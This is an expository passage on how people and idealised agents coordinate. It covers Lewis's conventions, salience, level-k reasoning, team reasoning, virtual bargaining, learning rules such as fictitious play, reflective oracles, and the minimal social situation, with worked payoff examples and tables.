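The philosopher David Lewis applied Schelling's idea to situations that recur. According to *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, Lewis wanted an analysis of convention like David Hume's and used Schelling's coordination games to develop it. In *Convention* (1969), he treated a *convention* as a regularity in behaviour that each person follows because others do, when a different regularity would also have worked. Keeping left on the road is a convention in this sense, but sheltering from the rain isn't, because people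 would do it whatever others did.

In Lewis's account, a solution that worked last time stands out because it worked. If ego and alter both kept left yesterday, and each saw the other do so, keeping left stands out today.

1. Ego takes yesterday as a reason to expect alter to keep left today.
2. Ego assumes that alter draws conclusions from the past in much the same way. Alter therefore has a reason to expect ego to keep left.
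3. Ego assumes that alter can work out step 2 as well. Alter therefore has a reason to think that ego expects alter to keep left.

Ego and alter could continue this reasoning, but every further step also favours left, so it doesn't matter where they stop. Ego reaches these expectations of expectations by reproducing alter's reasoning, and both start from an event they saw together.

In *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003), Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden argue that game theorists missed much of this because they took their ideas of common knowledge and convention from later writers. Those writers defined common knowledge by what people know about each other's knowledge, whereas Lewis described how people could come to have it. In Cubitt and Sugden's reconstruction, an event makes something common knowledge under four conditions. First, whenever the event happens, everyone has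 reason to believe that it has. Second, it gives everyone reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe this. Third, it gives everyone reason to believe the thing in question, such as that people will keep left. Fourth, everyone has reason to believe that the others draw conclusions in the same way. The endless series of expectations follows from these conditions. The first condition fails for the friends at the frozen lake, because ego's message can go out without alter having any reason to believe that it did.

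The condition about drawing the same conclusions is hard to meet. Suppose that yesterday the hedge was on ego's left. Ego walked beside the hedge and alter took the open side, so both kept left. Today they meet on the way back, with the hedge on ego's right. Ego remembers that they kept left, and takes the open side. Alter remembers that ego walks beside the hedge, and also takes the open side. They collide, although both remember yesterday correctly and follow precedent. Today resembles yesterday in many ways, and precedent helps only people who notice the same resemblance, so it depends on salience too.

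Lewis's account also needs a first precedent, which can come from an agreement, a focal point or luck. In evolutionary models, conventions can arise through blind adjustment among creatures that don't reason about each other.

### Why salience doesn't follow from rationality

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in 1989 that even if left is the salient side and both walkers know it, it doesn't follow that two rational walkers will keep left. *Common salience* (Geurts, 2015) sets out her argument, which can be applied to ego and alter on the path. Ego wants to pass and has no interest in doing what is conspicuous for its own sake, so ego has a reason to keep left only if ego expects alter to. Alter is in the same position, and has a reason to keep left only if alter expects ego to. Predicting that alter will keep left because left is salient therefore presupposes that alter already expects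 ego to keep left, which is what salience was supposed to explain.

The difficulty remains even when the salient option is better for everyone. In the game Hi-Lo, each player gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and 0 if they choose differently. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) cites evidence that virtually everyone chooses High. But both choosing Low is also an equilibrium, and a rational player who expects the other to choose Low will choose Low.

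Ego cannot consistently justify choosing High by assuming, for lack of any knowledge about alter's choice, that alter is equally likely to choose High or Low. Under that assumption, High earns ego 1 on average and Low earns 1/2, so ego chooses High. But alter can reason in the same way, and ego knows this, so ego should be certain that alter will choose High. As Gold and Colman point out, this conclusion contradicts the assumption that High and Low are equally likely.

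A rational person can still use salience. If ego has noticed that people tend to go for what stands out, ego has ordinary evidence about alter, and on the path any probability above 50% is enough. Geurts similarly argues that people's everyday reasoning falls short of full rationality and that it is rational to allow for this in others. Salience therefore helps people who know something about human psychology, but two players who each knew only that the other was perfectly rational couldn't use it.

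### Picking freely and picking to match

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, measured how much people change their answers when they want to match someone else's. One group named a flower, a colour, a year and a positive number, in any way they liked. People in the other group were each trying to give the same answer as an unknown partner in the room. Geurts lists the most common answers:

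| Question | Picking freely | Picking to match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any flower | Rose 35.2%, daffodil 13.6%, daisy 10.2% | Rose 66.7%, daisy 13.3%, daffodil 6.7% |
| Any colour | Blue 38.6%, red 33.0%, green 12.5% | Red 58.9%, blue 27.8% |
| Any year | 1971 8.0%, 1990 6.8%, 2000 6.8% | 1990 61.1%, 2000 11.1%, 1969 5.6% |
| Any positive number | 7 11.4%, 2 10.2%, 10 5.7% | 1 40.0%, 7 14.4%, 10 13.3% |

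These percentages imply that two people naming years freely would agree at most about 6% of the time, while two people trying to match would agree about 39% of the time. For numbers, the chance of agreement rises from less than 6% to about 21%. People trying to match do much better than chance, but most pairs would still fail to match on numbers.

When naming a flower, people who wanted to match mostly chose the answer that was already most popular, but on the other questions they switched to a different one. Only 4.5% of the free pickers named the number 1, compared with 40% of those trying to match. A person looking for a rule that would lead two strangers to the same number might well think of choosing the first one. The choice of 1990 may reflect a similar rule, if that was the current year. Red was less popular than blue until people had to match, so the preference for red among Scott-Phillips's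 pairs may have been partly a guess about what a partner would choose.

The percentages alone don't show how people arrived at these answers. They may have looked for a rule, as Schelling thought, or tried to guess what most people would name without thinking. A correct guess would have led them to blue and 1971, but they may have guessed wrongly, for example by believing that most people think of red first.

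*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tests language models on coordination games devised for people, along with a bargaining game. Lewis's account suggests that it matters who plays whom. Two copies of one model draw the same conclusions from the same facts, so Cubitt and Sugden's last condition holds automatically. A model and a person, or models from two different companies, are more like two strangers.

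### Reasoning more steps than the other

The economist John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest. Each has to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be. Keynes thought that some people carried this reasoning to a fourth or fifth degree, or higher. Economists now test such reasoning with a game in which everyone chooses a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the person closest to two-thirds of the average.

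Common knowledge of rationality gives a definite answer here, as it did for the bakers. Even if everyone chose 100, two-thirds of the average would be about 67, so nobody should choose a higher number. If nobody chooses above 67, nobody should choose above 44, and so on. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.

In *level-k* models, people stop early. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, and picks at random or takes something salient. A level-1 player chooses a best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player chooses a best response to level-1 players, and so on. If random choices average 50, level 1 chooses 33.3, level 2 chooses 22.2, level 3 chooses 14.8 and level 4 chooses 9.9. (In a large group, a player's own number hardly affects the average.)

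In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had 67 people play this version in four groups, with a prize of 20 marks per round. The average first choice was 36.7. Nobody chose 0, and only about 6% chose a number below 10. Almost half chose numbers close to 33 or 22. The best choice would have been about 25, so someone who reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost to someone who stopped after two steps. Choices fell over the next three rounds, but Nagel found no sign that people were reasoning more deeply. Most started from the previous round's average instead of from 50.

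Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed one assumption. In their model, a player who takes k steps thinks that the others take anywhere from 0 to k − 1 steps, and knows the relative shares of those players correctly. The share of people taking k steps is e^(−τ) τ^k / k!, where τ is the average number of steps. With τ = 1.5, the two-thirds game works out as follows:

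| Steps | Share of players | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 22% | Random, 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 22.8 |

For example, someone taking two steps thinks that 40% of the others choose at random and 60% choose 33.3, so they expect an average of 40 and choose two-thirds of that, 26.7. The predicted average for the whole group is about 33.5, and Camerer and colleagues report that real groups typically average between 20 and 35. They found that an average of 1.5 steps also fits many other games, though their estimate was about 1 for a group of company chief executives and 3.7 for game theorists.

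The model can also produce good coordination. In one game, several firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. About the right number enter, even on the first try, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said looked "like magic". In the model, people who think further ahead enter when they expect the others to leave room, as if they were moving after the others.

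These models remove the circle by assuming that people hold mistaken beliefs. Ego and alter each think the other takes fewer steps of reasoning, so at least one of them is wrong, and both are wrong if they take the same number of steps. Camerer and colleagues considered letting players realize that others think as far as they do, but each level would then have needed its own fixed point, which would have brought the circle back. That version also fitted the data worse.

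In the chase, a level-1 Moriarty thinks Holmes is equally likely to get out at either station, and so goes to Dover. A level-2 Holmes expects this and gets out at Canterbury, as he does in the story. A level-3 Moriarty would catch him there. Each man's choice is definite because he assumes that the other reasons exactly one level below him.

People's beliefs about others are roughly of this kind. Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017), in *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, had some people play games and others predict what they would do. The predictors often expected a few naive players and others who chose a best response to the naive ones.

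Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, tested experimentally whether shallow reasoning explains why people keep information to themselves. If job applicants can prove how healthy they are, the healthiest will do so, and employers will assume that anyone who stays silent is less healthy. The next healthiest then have a reason to disclose, and so on down the line. In experiments, people often disclose less than this argument implies. Benndorf and colleagues compared a version in which everyone decides at once with one in which people in effect decide in turn. People who decide in turn don't have to imagine the earlier steps, so they should disclose more if shallow reasoning is the obstacle.

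Limited reasoning helps much less on the path. If level-0 walkers choose a side at random, left and right are equally good for a level-1 walker, who may as well choose at random too. The same is then true at every higher level. The models predict coordination only if level-0 walkers already favour a side, for example because it is salient, and ego and alter both know which side that is. Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan object in *The Paradox of Social Interaction* (2022) that the level-0 rule of thumb then explains all of the coordination. If people have such a rule, they could follow it without reasoning about each other.

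In a stag hunt, the models often predict the worse outcome, in which both players hunt hares. With the payoffs of Aumann's version, a level-1 hunter earns 4.5 on average by hunting the stag and 7.5 by hunting hares, and so hunts hares, as do all higher levels. This fits the results in Manchester, where players without messages rarely both made the risky choice. The models don't explain why people in Barcelona made it so often after a written note.

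### Asking what "we" should do

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that ego can ask "What should we do, and what is my part in it?" instead of "What should I do, given what alter will do?" This is *team reasoning*. A team-reasoning player looks for the combination of choices that is best for the group and, if there is only one, does their part. In Hi-Lo, the best combination is High and High, so each player chooses High.

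Team reasoning is different from caring about the other person. In Hi-Lo, both players always get the same payoff, so even a completely unselfish ego faces the same payoffs and the same two equilibria. Gold and Colman use this to argue that team reasoning has to change who is choosing. A pair choosing as one agent has one best option, but if ego and alter choose as separate agents, each still has to predict the other.

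Bacharach and Sugden disagreed about what happens when alter may not be team reasoning. Bacharach wrote ω for the probability that a player is. In Aumann's stag hunt, if anyone who isn't team reasoning hunts hares, the plan "we both hunt the stag" gives a team-reasoning ego and alter an expected total payoff of 18ω + 8(1 − ω), compared with 14 if both hunt hares. A team that wants the largest total does better with the stag plan when ω is above 0.6. A player who maximizes only their own payoff does better hunting the stag when the probability that alter will hunt it is above 7/8.

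Bacharach's theory can require ego to deliver even to someone certain to cheat. In the traders' Prisoner's Dilemma, the total payoff is 5 if one delivers and the other cheats, and 2 if both cheat, so a team reasoner who only adds up the payoffs would still deliver. Sugden rejected this. In his version, people team reason only for mutual benefit, and only if they have reason to believe that the others will do so too.

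Both versions of team reasoning still require ego to know something about alter. Bacharach thought that people come to see themselves as "we" through a psychological process, which a game like Hi-Lo tends to set off. This breaks the circle, but it relies on a fact about human minds, much as salience does. Ego also needs the right value of ω, and the theory assumes that players' beliefs about ω are correct in equilibrium. Under Sugden's requirement, ego joins the team if alter does, and alter joins if ego does, which is the original problem again. Sugden's examples of what could reassure them are a loudspeaker announcement and an existing convention, so his solution depends on communication or precedent.

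Gold and Colman doubt that a theory of rational choice can tell people which "we" to belong to, as the philosopher Susan Hurley hoped it could. People need a goal before they can reason about means, and goals belong either to ego or to the group, so ego can't use this reasoning to choose between its own goals and the group's without already taking one side. Gold and Colman think the better arguments for joining a group are moral.

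### Imagined negotiations

Team reasoning also leaves open how a team should weigh its members' conflicting interests. Jennifer Misyak, Nick Chater and their co-authors propose an answer called *virtual bargaining*, in which people work out what they would agree to if they could negotiate, and then do it without negotiating.

Chater and colleagues imagine two business rivals who must sit opposite each other at a restaurant table by the sea. One pair of chairs gives one of them a perfect view and the other none, and the remaining pair gives both a partial view. If it is common knowledge between them that one lives far inland and the other sees the sea every day, it may be obvious that the one from inland would get the perfect view. Power also matters. When a gangster hands his frightened sidekick a stolen watch, the sidekick looks at it and gives it back, but when the sidekick hands the gangster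 a stolen watch, the gangster keeps it. A team that maximized total welfare might give the watch to the poorer man, but both men know they would actually agree that the gangster gets it.

According to *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, people can either imagine a negotiation or, without conscious thought, behave as if they had negotiated. The second possibility makes the theory more plausible for quick encounters but harder to test, since many different processes could lead to the same behaviour.

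Gold and Colman object that an imagined agreement gives nobody a reason to keep it, quoting the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Ego should do what the two would have agreed to only if alter will too, and alter is in the same position. Chater and colleagues make a similar objection about hints. When someone passes you a book, they may be giving it to you or just showing it to you. A casual wave of the hand settles this only if you both interpret it the same way, and that is a new coordination problem.

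They answer that the reasoning has to start from *common ground*, roughly what game theorists call common knowledge, and that people can often recognize it directly, for example when they hear a public announcement or share a fact that everybody learns at school. If a third person whispers to you that the book is a present, you know what the giver intends, but it isn't common ground between you, and thanking the giver too early would be embarrassing. The "we" therefore consists of people who share common ground and interpret it the same way, which is very close to what Lewis required. This improves on an endless series of guesses, but it works best for people who already have a lot in common.

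*Virtual bargaining* (2014) mentions two people passing in a corridor without colliding as an example of coordination the theory should help explain. If they could talk, the first proposal would settle which side each takes. In an imagined negotiation nobody speaks first, so ego can imagine agreeing on left while alter imagines agreeing on right. Both agreements would be equally good for the pair, so a team reasoner would face the same tie. Ego and alter could both think of the side on which people drive, but they would then be relying on Schelling's focal point.

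## Learning to predict someone who is also learning

Two strangers who meet once must each guess how the other thinks. If they meet every day, each can also use the other's past behaviour to predict what they will do. But because both are doing this, each is trying to predict behaviour that changes in response to their own.

### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed the simplest learning rule, *fictitious play*, in 1951. Each player tracks how often the other has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as the probabilities for the next round, and picks a best response.

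Matching pennies, the coin game that Rowena and Colin played, is a good test. Here ego wins if the sides match, and alter wins if they don't. Like the chase to Dover, this game has only one equilibrium, in which both toss their coins fairly. Suppose both players start with heads and repeat their last choice whenever their counts are tied:

| Rounds | Ego shows | Alter shows | Winner | Ego's heads so far | Alter's heads so far |
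| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Heads | Heads | Ego | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 2–3 | Heads | Tails | Alter | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 4–7 | Tails | Tails | Ego | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| 8–13 | Tails | Heads | Alter | 3 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| 14–21 | Heads | Heads | Ego | 11 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| 22–31 | Heads | Tails | Alter | 21 of 31 | 15 of 31 |

After round 1, alter expects heads and switches to tails. Ego keeps showing heads until alter's tails outnumber alter's heads, then switches to tails. The game continues this way, with each run two rounds longer than the one before.

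The shares of heads do approach one half, and after 10,101 rounds neither player's share is more than about one percentage point away. But by then the runs are 200 rounds long, so an onlooker who always guessed that a player would repeat the last move would almost never be wrong. Yet each player believes that the other is more or less tossing a coin. Foster and Young (2001) point out in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that average behaviour can look like a Nash equilibrium to an observer, even though the players never play one and never learn to predict each other.

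On the path, the averages can hide a complete failure to coordinate. Suppose ego starts out expecting alter to keep left, alter starts out expecting ego to keep right, and each gives this hunch the weight of half an observation. Ego keeps left, alter keeps right, and they collide. This one observation outweighs the hunch, so both switch sides and collide again. The counts then favor the original sides, so they switch back and collide a third time, and the cycle repeats forever. Each uses both sides equally often, as in the coin-toss equilibrium, but they never pass each other, whereas two people tossing coins would pass half the time.

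With three actions, even the shares can fail to settle. Lloyd Shapley published the standard example in 1964. Suppose ego and alter each choose A, B or C. Ego wins 1 by matching alter. Alter wins 1 by being one letter ahead of ego, with A coming after C. These are the payoffs:

| | Alter: A | Alter: B | Alter: C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ego: A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ego: B | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
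| Ego: C | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each letter a third of the time. If both start with A and follow the same rules as before, alter moves to B, ego follows, alter moves to C, ego follows, and so on in a cycle. The runs last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29, 44 and 66 rounds, so each soon makes up about the same fraction of all the rounds played so far, and the share of each letter never settles. Ego has chosen C 69% of the time after 45 rounds and 26% after 118. The players do better than in equilibrium because one of them wins in each round, whereas equilibrium players both get nothing a third of the time.

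Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, traces these problems to a false belief. A fictitious player acts as if the other player draws every move from the same fixed odds, whatever has happened before. But both players react to the past. The players in Shapley's game cycle through their moves in a pattern any onlooker could see, and they miss it because their beliefs rule it out.

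### A grain of truth

The obvious remedy is to let players consider more possibilities. In a repeated game, a *strategy* is a complete plan that gives a move, or odds for each move, after every possible history, so it includes how the player will learn. Ego can start by assigning probabilities to many strategies Alter might be using, then update them by Bayes's rule after each round.

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that players can learn to predict each other if their beliefs are compatible with what the others actually do. The simplest way to meet this condition is for each player to give some positive probability, however small, to the others' true strategies. Game theorists call this a *grain of truth*.

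A small grain is enough because it limits how often ego can be badly surprised. Suppose ego gives alter's true plan a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the plan involves no randomness. Then ego's probability for the whole series of moves alter makes can never fall below 1 in 1,000. Each move to which ego gave a probability of 50% or less cuts the probability of the series at least in half. Ten such surprises would reduce it to 1 in 1,024 or less, so ego can have at most nine, even if the two play forever.

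If both players predict accurately and choose best responses, their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. They don't need to know each other's payoffs or to know that the other is rational. Aumann and Brandenburger's players had to know each other's conjectures from the start, but these players can learn what they need. They may still be wrong about situations that never come up. For example, a trader may wrongly believe that the other would cheat forever after a single late delivery, and never find out because every delivery is on time. Kalai and Lehrer showed that even with such errors, some equilibrium gives nearly the same play.

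The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will approach. Two traders in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma may end up delivering or cheating, since both can be equilibria.

Kalai and Lehrer gave an example in which the condition holds. Suppose each trader considers only plans of the form "deliver until day t, then cheat forever, but if anyone cheats earlier, cheat forever from then on", where t can be infinite. If ego is sure that alter will start cheating on day 30, and cares enough about the future, ego does best to start on day 29, which is also a plan of this form. Whatever probabilities ego gives to alter's plans, some plan in the same set is a best response, so neither trader ever does something that the other had ruled out.

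### When the best response falls outside the set

Such sets are hard to find. In Nachbar's example, two people play matching pennies, and each assumes that the other always shows heads, always shows tails or always tosses a fair coin. Suppose ego gives each possibility a probability of 1/3.

1. Suppose alter shows heads in round 1. Ego can rule out "always tails". "Always heads" now has a probability of 2/3 and the coin 1/3, so the chance of heads in round 2 is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. Ego should show heads.
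2. If alter's first move had been tails, ego should have shown tails by the same calculation.
3. So a best plan for ego is to see what alter shows first and show that from then on. This is not one of the three strategies. By the same reasoning, alter's best plan is to show the opposite of ego's first move from then on, and this is not one of the three either.

Each player now does something the other was certain would not happen. If both show heads in round 1, ego shows heads from then on and alter shows tails, so alter wins every round. Having seen both heads and tails from alter, ego is sure that alter is tossing a coin, and against a coin heads does as well as tails, so ego has no reason to switch. Ego is still sure after twenty tails in a row, which a fair coin produces about once in a million tries, because ego has already ruled out the other two possibilities.

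The same thing can happen on the path, where the players want to help each other. In the first meeting, ego keeps left and alter keeps right, and they collide. Each then takes the side the other took, and they collide again. Now each has seen the other on both sides, concludes that the other is equally likely to take either, and has no reason to change.

Adding the missing plans to the set doesn't solve the problem, because more complicated beliefs lead to more complicated best responses. For example, if alter thinks that ego may be copying alter's first move, a good plan for alter is to show heads once and tails from then on, and the larger set doesn't include that plan either.

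In the published version, Nachbar (1997) proved that this is a general problem. For any plan without randomness that ego might choose in matching pennies, alter could use a counter-plan that works out ego's next move and does the opposite, winning every time. If ego thought that alter might do this and could learn to recognize it, ego would change course after enough losses, so the original plan wasn't a best response. Ego can therefore be optimizing only if ego has ruled out the counter-plan. But the counter-plan is ego's plan with heads and tails swapped, so it is hard to see why a cautious player would rule it out.

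The theorem assumes that the set of plans players consider is *neutral*. Among other things, the set must not depend on the payoffs, must treat both players and all actions alike, and must include simple variations on any plan in it. If it contains a plan that randomizes, it must also contain a version that doesn't. In matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and the Battle of the Sexes, no neutral set allows both players to learn to predict every plan in the set and also find a best response within it. The same holds for many other games if the players are impatient enough.

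Nachbar claimed only that caution and rationality don't guarantee successful learning. To guarantee it, the players need beliefs that fit each other to some extent before they start. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003) extended the result to weaker conditions.

Considering every possible plan would not help. For any forecasting method, there is a plan that goes left whenever the method gives left a probability of at most 1/2, and right otherwise. Against this plan, the forecast is wrong by at least 1/2 every time.

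Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar's requirement is too strong. Players need to predict only the plans that an optimizing opponent would choose, not every plan in the set. With this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games. This helps the walkers, but ego still has to start with suitable beliefs about what an optimizing alter would do.

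### When payoffs are private

Foster and Young reached a more drastic conclusion with a modified game of matching pennies. The winner gets a prize that depends on the outcome, such as an ice cream cone or a bag of chips, and neither player knows exactly how much the other likes each prize.

If both players predict well, at least one of them has to be randomizing, because otherwise both would know what was coming and the loser would switch. But a perfectly rational player randomizes only if both options have exactly the same expected value. Suppose matching on heads is worth 1.03 to ego, matching on tails is worth 0.98, and losing is worth 0. Ego is indifferent only if ego thinks the chance of alter showing heads is exactly 98/201. Ego's forecast depends on ego's initial beliefs and the moves so far, so only finitely many forecasts are possible after any given number of rounds. If tastes can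 vary continuously, the probability that one of those forecasts would make ego indifferent is zero.

This argument covers players who care only about the present round. Foster and Young also proved the result for players who plan ahead, whatever their beliefs and however they learn. In matching pennies and similar games with slightly uncertain payoffs, there is probability 1 that at least one player never learns to predict and that play never comes close to equilibrium.

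Harsanyi had used small private differences in payoffs to *justify* mixed equilibria. In his approach these differences, such as Holmes's seasickness, vary from day to day, so Holmes's choices look random to Moriarty. Foster and Young's players have fixed tastes, so each makes a definite choice after any given history. Their result also requires perfect rationality, since a player who treated a payoff difference of a millionth as a tie could keep tossing coins. It concerns games in which every equilibrium is mixed, so it doesn't show that the walkers must fail.

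### Reflective oracles

Computer scientists have found a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to its own members. They started from the problem of two programs that each try to predict the other by running it. The first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither finishes.

In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced a solution called a *reflective oracle*. In computing theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program, given this input, output heads with a probability above p?" The programs may toss coins, and they may consult the same oracle, even about themselves. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

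The last rule keeps the oracle consistent when a program acts against its predictions. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether the program is more likely than not to output heads, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs tails, so the answer is wrong. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs heads, so the answer is wrong again. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs heads with probability exactly 1/2, and the rule allows either answer. This is the equilibrium of matching pennies, with the oracle supplying the randomness.

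A player can use the oracle to choose between two actions. It builds a program that outputs "left" with a probability above 1/2 if left has the higher expected payoff, below 1/2 if right does, and exactly 1/2 if they are tied. It then asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2 and acts on the answer. In a tie, the oracle answers at random, with odds that keep everyone's predictions consistent.

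In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein considered all environments that programs with such an oracle can produce, and showed that the best-responding agents for this class also belong to it. Their agents don't need to know which game they are in. Instead, they use *Thompson sampling*: they pick one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, act for a while as if it were true, and then pick again. This makes them try things that a purely Bayesian agent might avoid as too risky. The agents approach an equilibrium, but Leike noted in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that two of them need not end up cooperating in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The outcome depends on their initial beliefs and on chance.

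In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found that this work hadn't quite solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which was about Bayesian players in a known game, and they filled the gap. Each of their players starts with a belief that gives weight to every strategy the oracle makes possible, including every strategy an ordinary program can compute. The players' true strategies are therefore always among those considered, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies.

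The class avoids Nachbar's theorem because it isn't neutral, since it contains randomizing strategies with no deterministic version in the class. It avoids Foster and Young's theorem because payoffs can't be arbitrary real numbers, and because the oracle can influence beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equally good. Avoiding Foster and Young's theorem this way seems less satisfying, since their point was that exact ties are too much of a coincidence to rely on.

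However, no computer can run these players exactly. Wyeth and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce better and better approximations to the oracle's answers but can never determine how close they are. The 2016 paper called its solution "purely theoretical" for now, but added that computable approximations exist.

All the players must also use the same oracle. Suppose each player's program queries the oracle about whether the other player is more likely than not to go left, and goes left if the answer is yes. A reflective oracle can consistently answer yes to both queries, answer no to both, or toss a fair coin for each. These answers produce the three equilibria of the path game, so which equilibrium the players reach depends on the oracle. If ego uses an oracle that answers yes and alter uses one that answers no, they collide.

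So reflective oracles explain only part of convergence. Wyeth and colleagues' players start out unsure of each other's strategies and learn to predict them. But the fixed point that makes their beliefs consistent is assumed, because the oracle contains it before they meet. Wyeth and colleagues grant that a shared oracle is hard to justify, but suggest that it might be reasonable for "members of a common culture", and Parsons would have agreed.

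Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses the same device for pure prediction. An ideal predictor that mixes all computable hypotheses is not itself computable, so it falls outside the class it predicts. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor belongs to the class it predicts. Kusum shows that this predictor can also learn a pattern in only part of what happens, such as a rule that every second symbol repeats the one before, even if the other symbols follow no computable rule. That would be useful against an alter who is predictable only in some situations, but Kusum does not address how to act on the predictions.

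### Agents that predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe agents that treat themselves as part of the world, and so predict their own actions along with everyone else's. An agent's own choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

In the trading example, suppose ego thinks alter will make the same choice as ego with probability c. Delivering then earns ego 3c on average, and cheating earns c + 5(1 − c), so delivering is better if c is above 5/7. For two identical copies c is 1, and both deliver. A standard game theorist would object that ego's choice doesn't *cause* alter's, so ego should cheat whatever alter is going to do. This is a long-running dispute between two theories of rational choice, and Meulemans and colleagues side with the one that treats ego's choice as evidence of alter's.

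They prove that such agents, given a grain of truth, approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including those about how similar the others are to it. This is not a Nash equilibrium, as the delivering traders show. The grain of truth again comes from reflective oracles, so these agents are idealized too.

Some agreement is also built into their initial beliefs, which favour worlds with short descriptions. A world with two similar agents has a shorter description than a world with two different ones, so the agents start out inclined to think others resemble them. On the path, this helps only if they are right. Two exact copies in the same position will keep to the same side, but two different walkers who each think "alter will do what I do" will feel safe on either side and can still collide.

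Some of the same researchers at Google tested a related, more practical idea on ordinary computers. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to play a Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds at a time. Each network played half its games against another network that was also learning, and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen odds of cooperating that depended only on the previous round. The networks were never told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to work it out from its moves.

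During training, the networks came to cooperate. Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps, which they tested separately. Networks that meet many different opponents learn to adapt to each one during a game. This lets an opponent *extort* them by rewarding them just enough to keep them cooperating while taking the larger share. When two networks that have learned to extort are trained against each other, each pushes the other toward more cooperation.

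Unlike the theorems, this work describes a path from not cooperating to cooperating, and the networks had no shared oracle. But it is an experiment on one game, and the researchers chose the mix of opponents, which strongly affected the result. Networks that trained only against another learner ended up defecting, as did networks that were told at the start of each game who their opponent was. Weis and colleagues argue that the latter never learned the kind of adaptation cooperation depended on because they didn't need to work out who their opponent was from its behaviour.

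## Reaching equilibrium without modelling the other party

The learners described so far all modelled the other player, even if only by counting past moves. A simpler learner would repeat whatever worked and drop whatever didn't. In 1956 the psychologists Sidowski, Wyckoff and Tabory tested an extreme case, in which two people affected each other without knowing it.

### Rewarding a stranger by accident

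Experimenters put two students in separate booths, each with two buttons, a points counter and electrodes on one hand. Each student believed he was working alone and tried to score as many points as possible. In fact, one of his buttons gave the other student a point, and the second gave that student an electric shock. Psychologists call this setup the *minimal social situation*. *Development of Cooperation Between Children in the Minimal Social Situation* (Siegel, 1976) reviews this experiment and those that followed.

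*Learning to cooperate without awareness in multiplayer minimal social situations* (Colman, Pulford and colleagues, 2010) gives a domestic example. Every morning Alf packs either raisins or cheese sticks for his son, and Beth packs either popcorn or peanuts for her daughter. Neither parent knows that the children share their snacks at school. Alf's son is allergic to peanuts and Beth's daughter to cheese, so each parent's choice determines whether the other's child falls ill.

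As in double contingency, each student's outcome depends on the other, but neither has any expectations about the other. Nash equilibrium doesn't predict which outcome they will reach either. Since neither student's choice affects his own result, all four combinations of buttons are equilibria, including the one in which they keep shocking each other.

In 1959 the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley suggested that people in this position repeat a choice after a reward and switch after a punishment, a rule now known as *win–stay, lose–shift*. If ego and alter press at the same moment, it works from every starting point:

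| Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both give points | Both give points | Both give points |
| Both give shocks | Both give points | Both give points |
| Ego gives a point, alter a shock | Both give shocks | Both give points |
| Ego gives a shock, alter a point | Both give shocks | Both give points |

In the third row, ego gets a shock and switches buttons, so ego now gives shocks too. Alter got a point and so presses the same button again. Both then get a shock and switch, and from then on both get a point every round.

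If they take turns, the same rule can fail. Suppose ego has just given a point and alter a shock.

1. Ego got a shock, so ego switches to giving shocks.
2. Alter got a shock, so alter switches to giving points.
3. Ego got a point, so ego goes on giving shocks.
4. Alter got a shock, so alter switches back to giving shocks.
5. Ego got a shock, so ego switches back to giving points.
6. Alter got a point, so alter goes on giving shocks, and they are back where they started.

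Two people can move from mutual shocks to mutual points only if both change at once. People who take turns can't do this, so they reach mutual reward only if both happen to begin with it.

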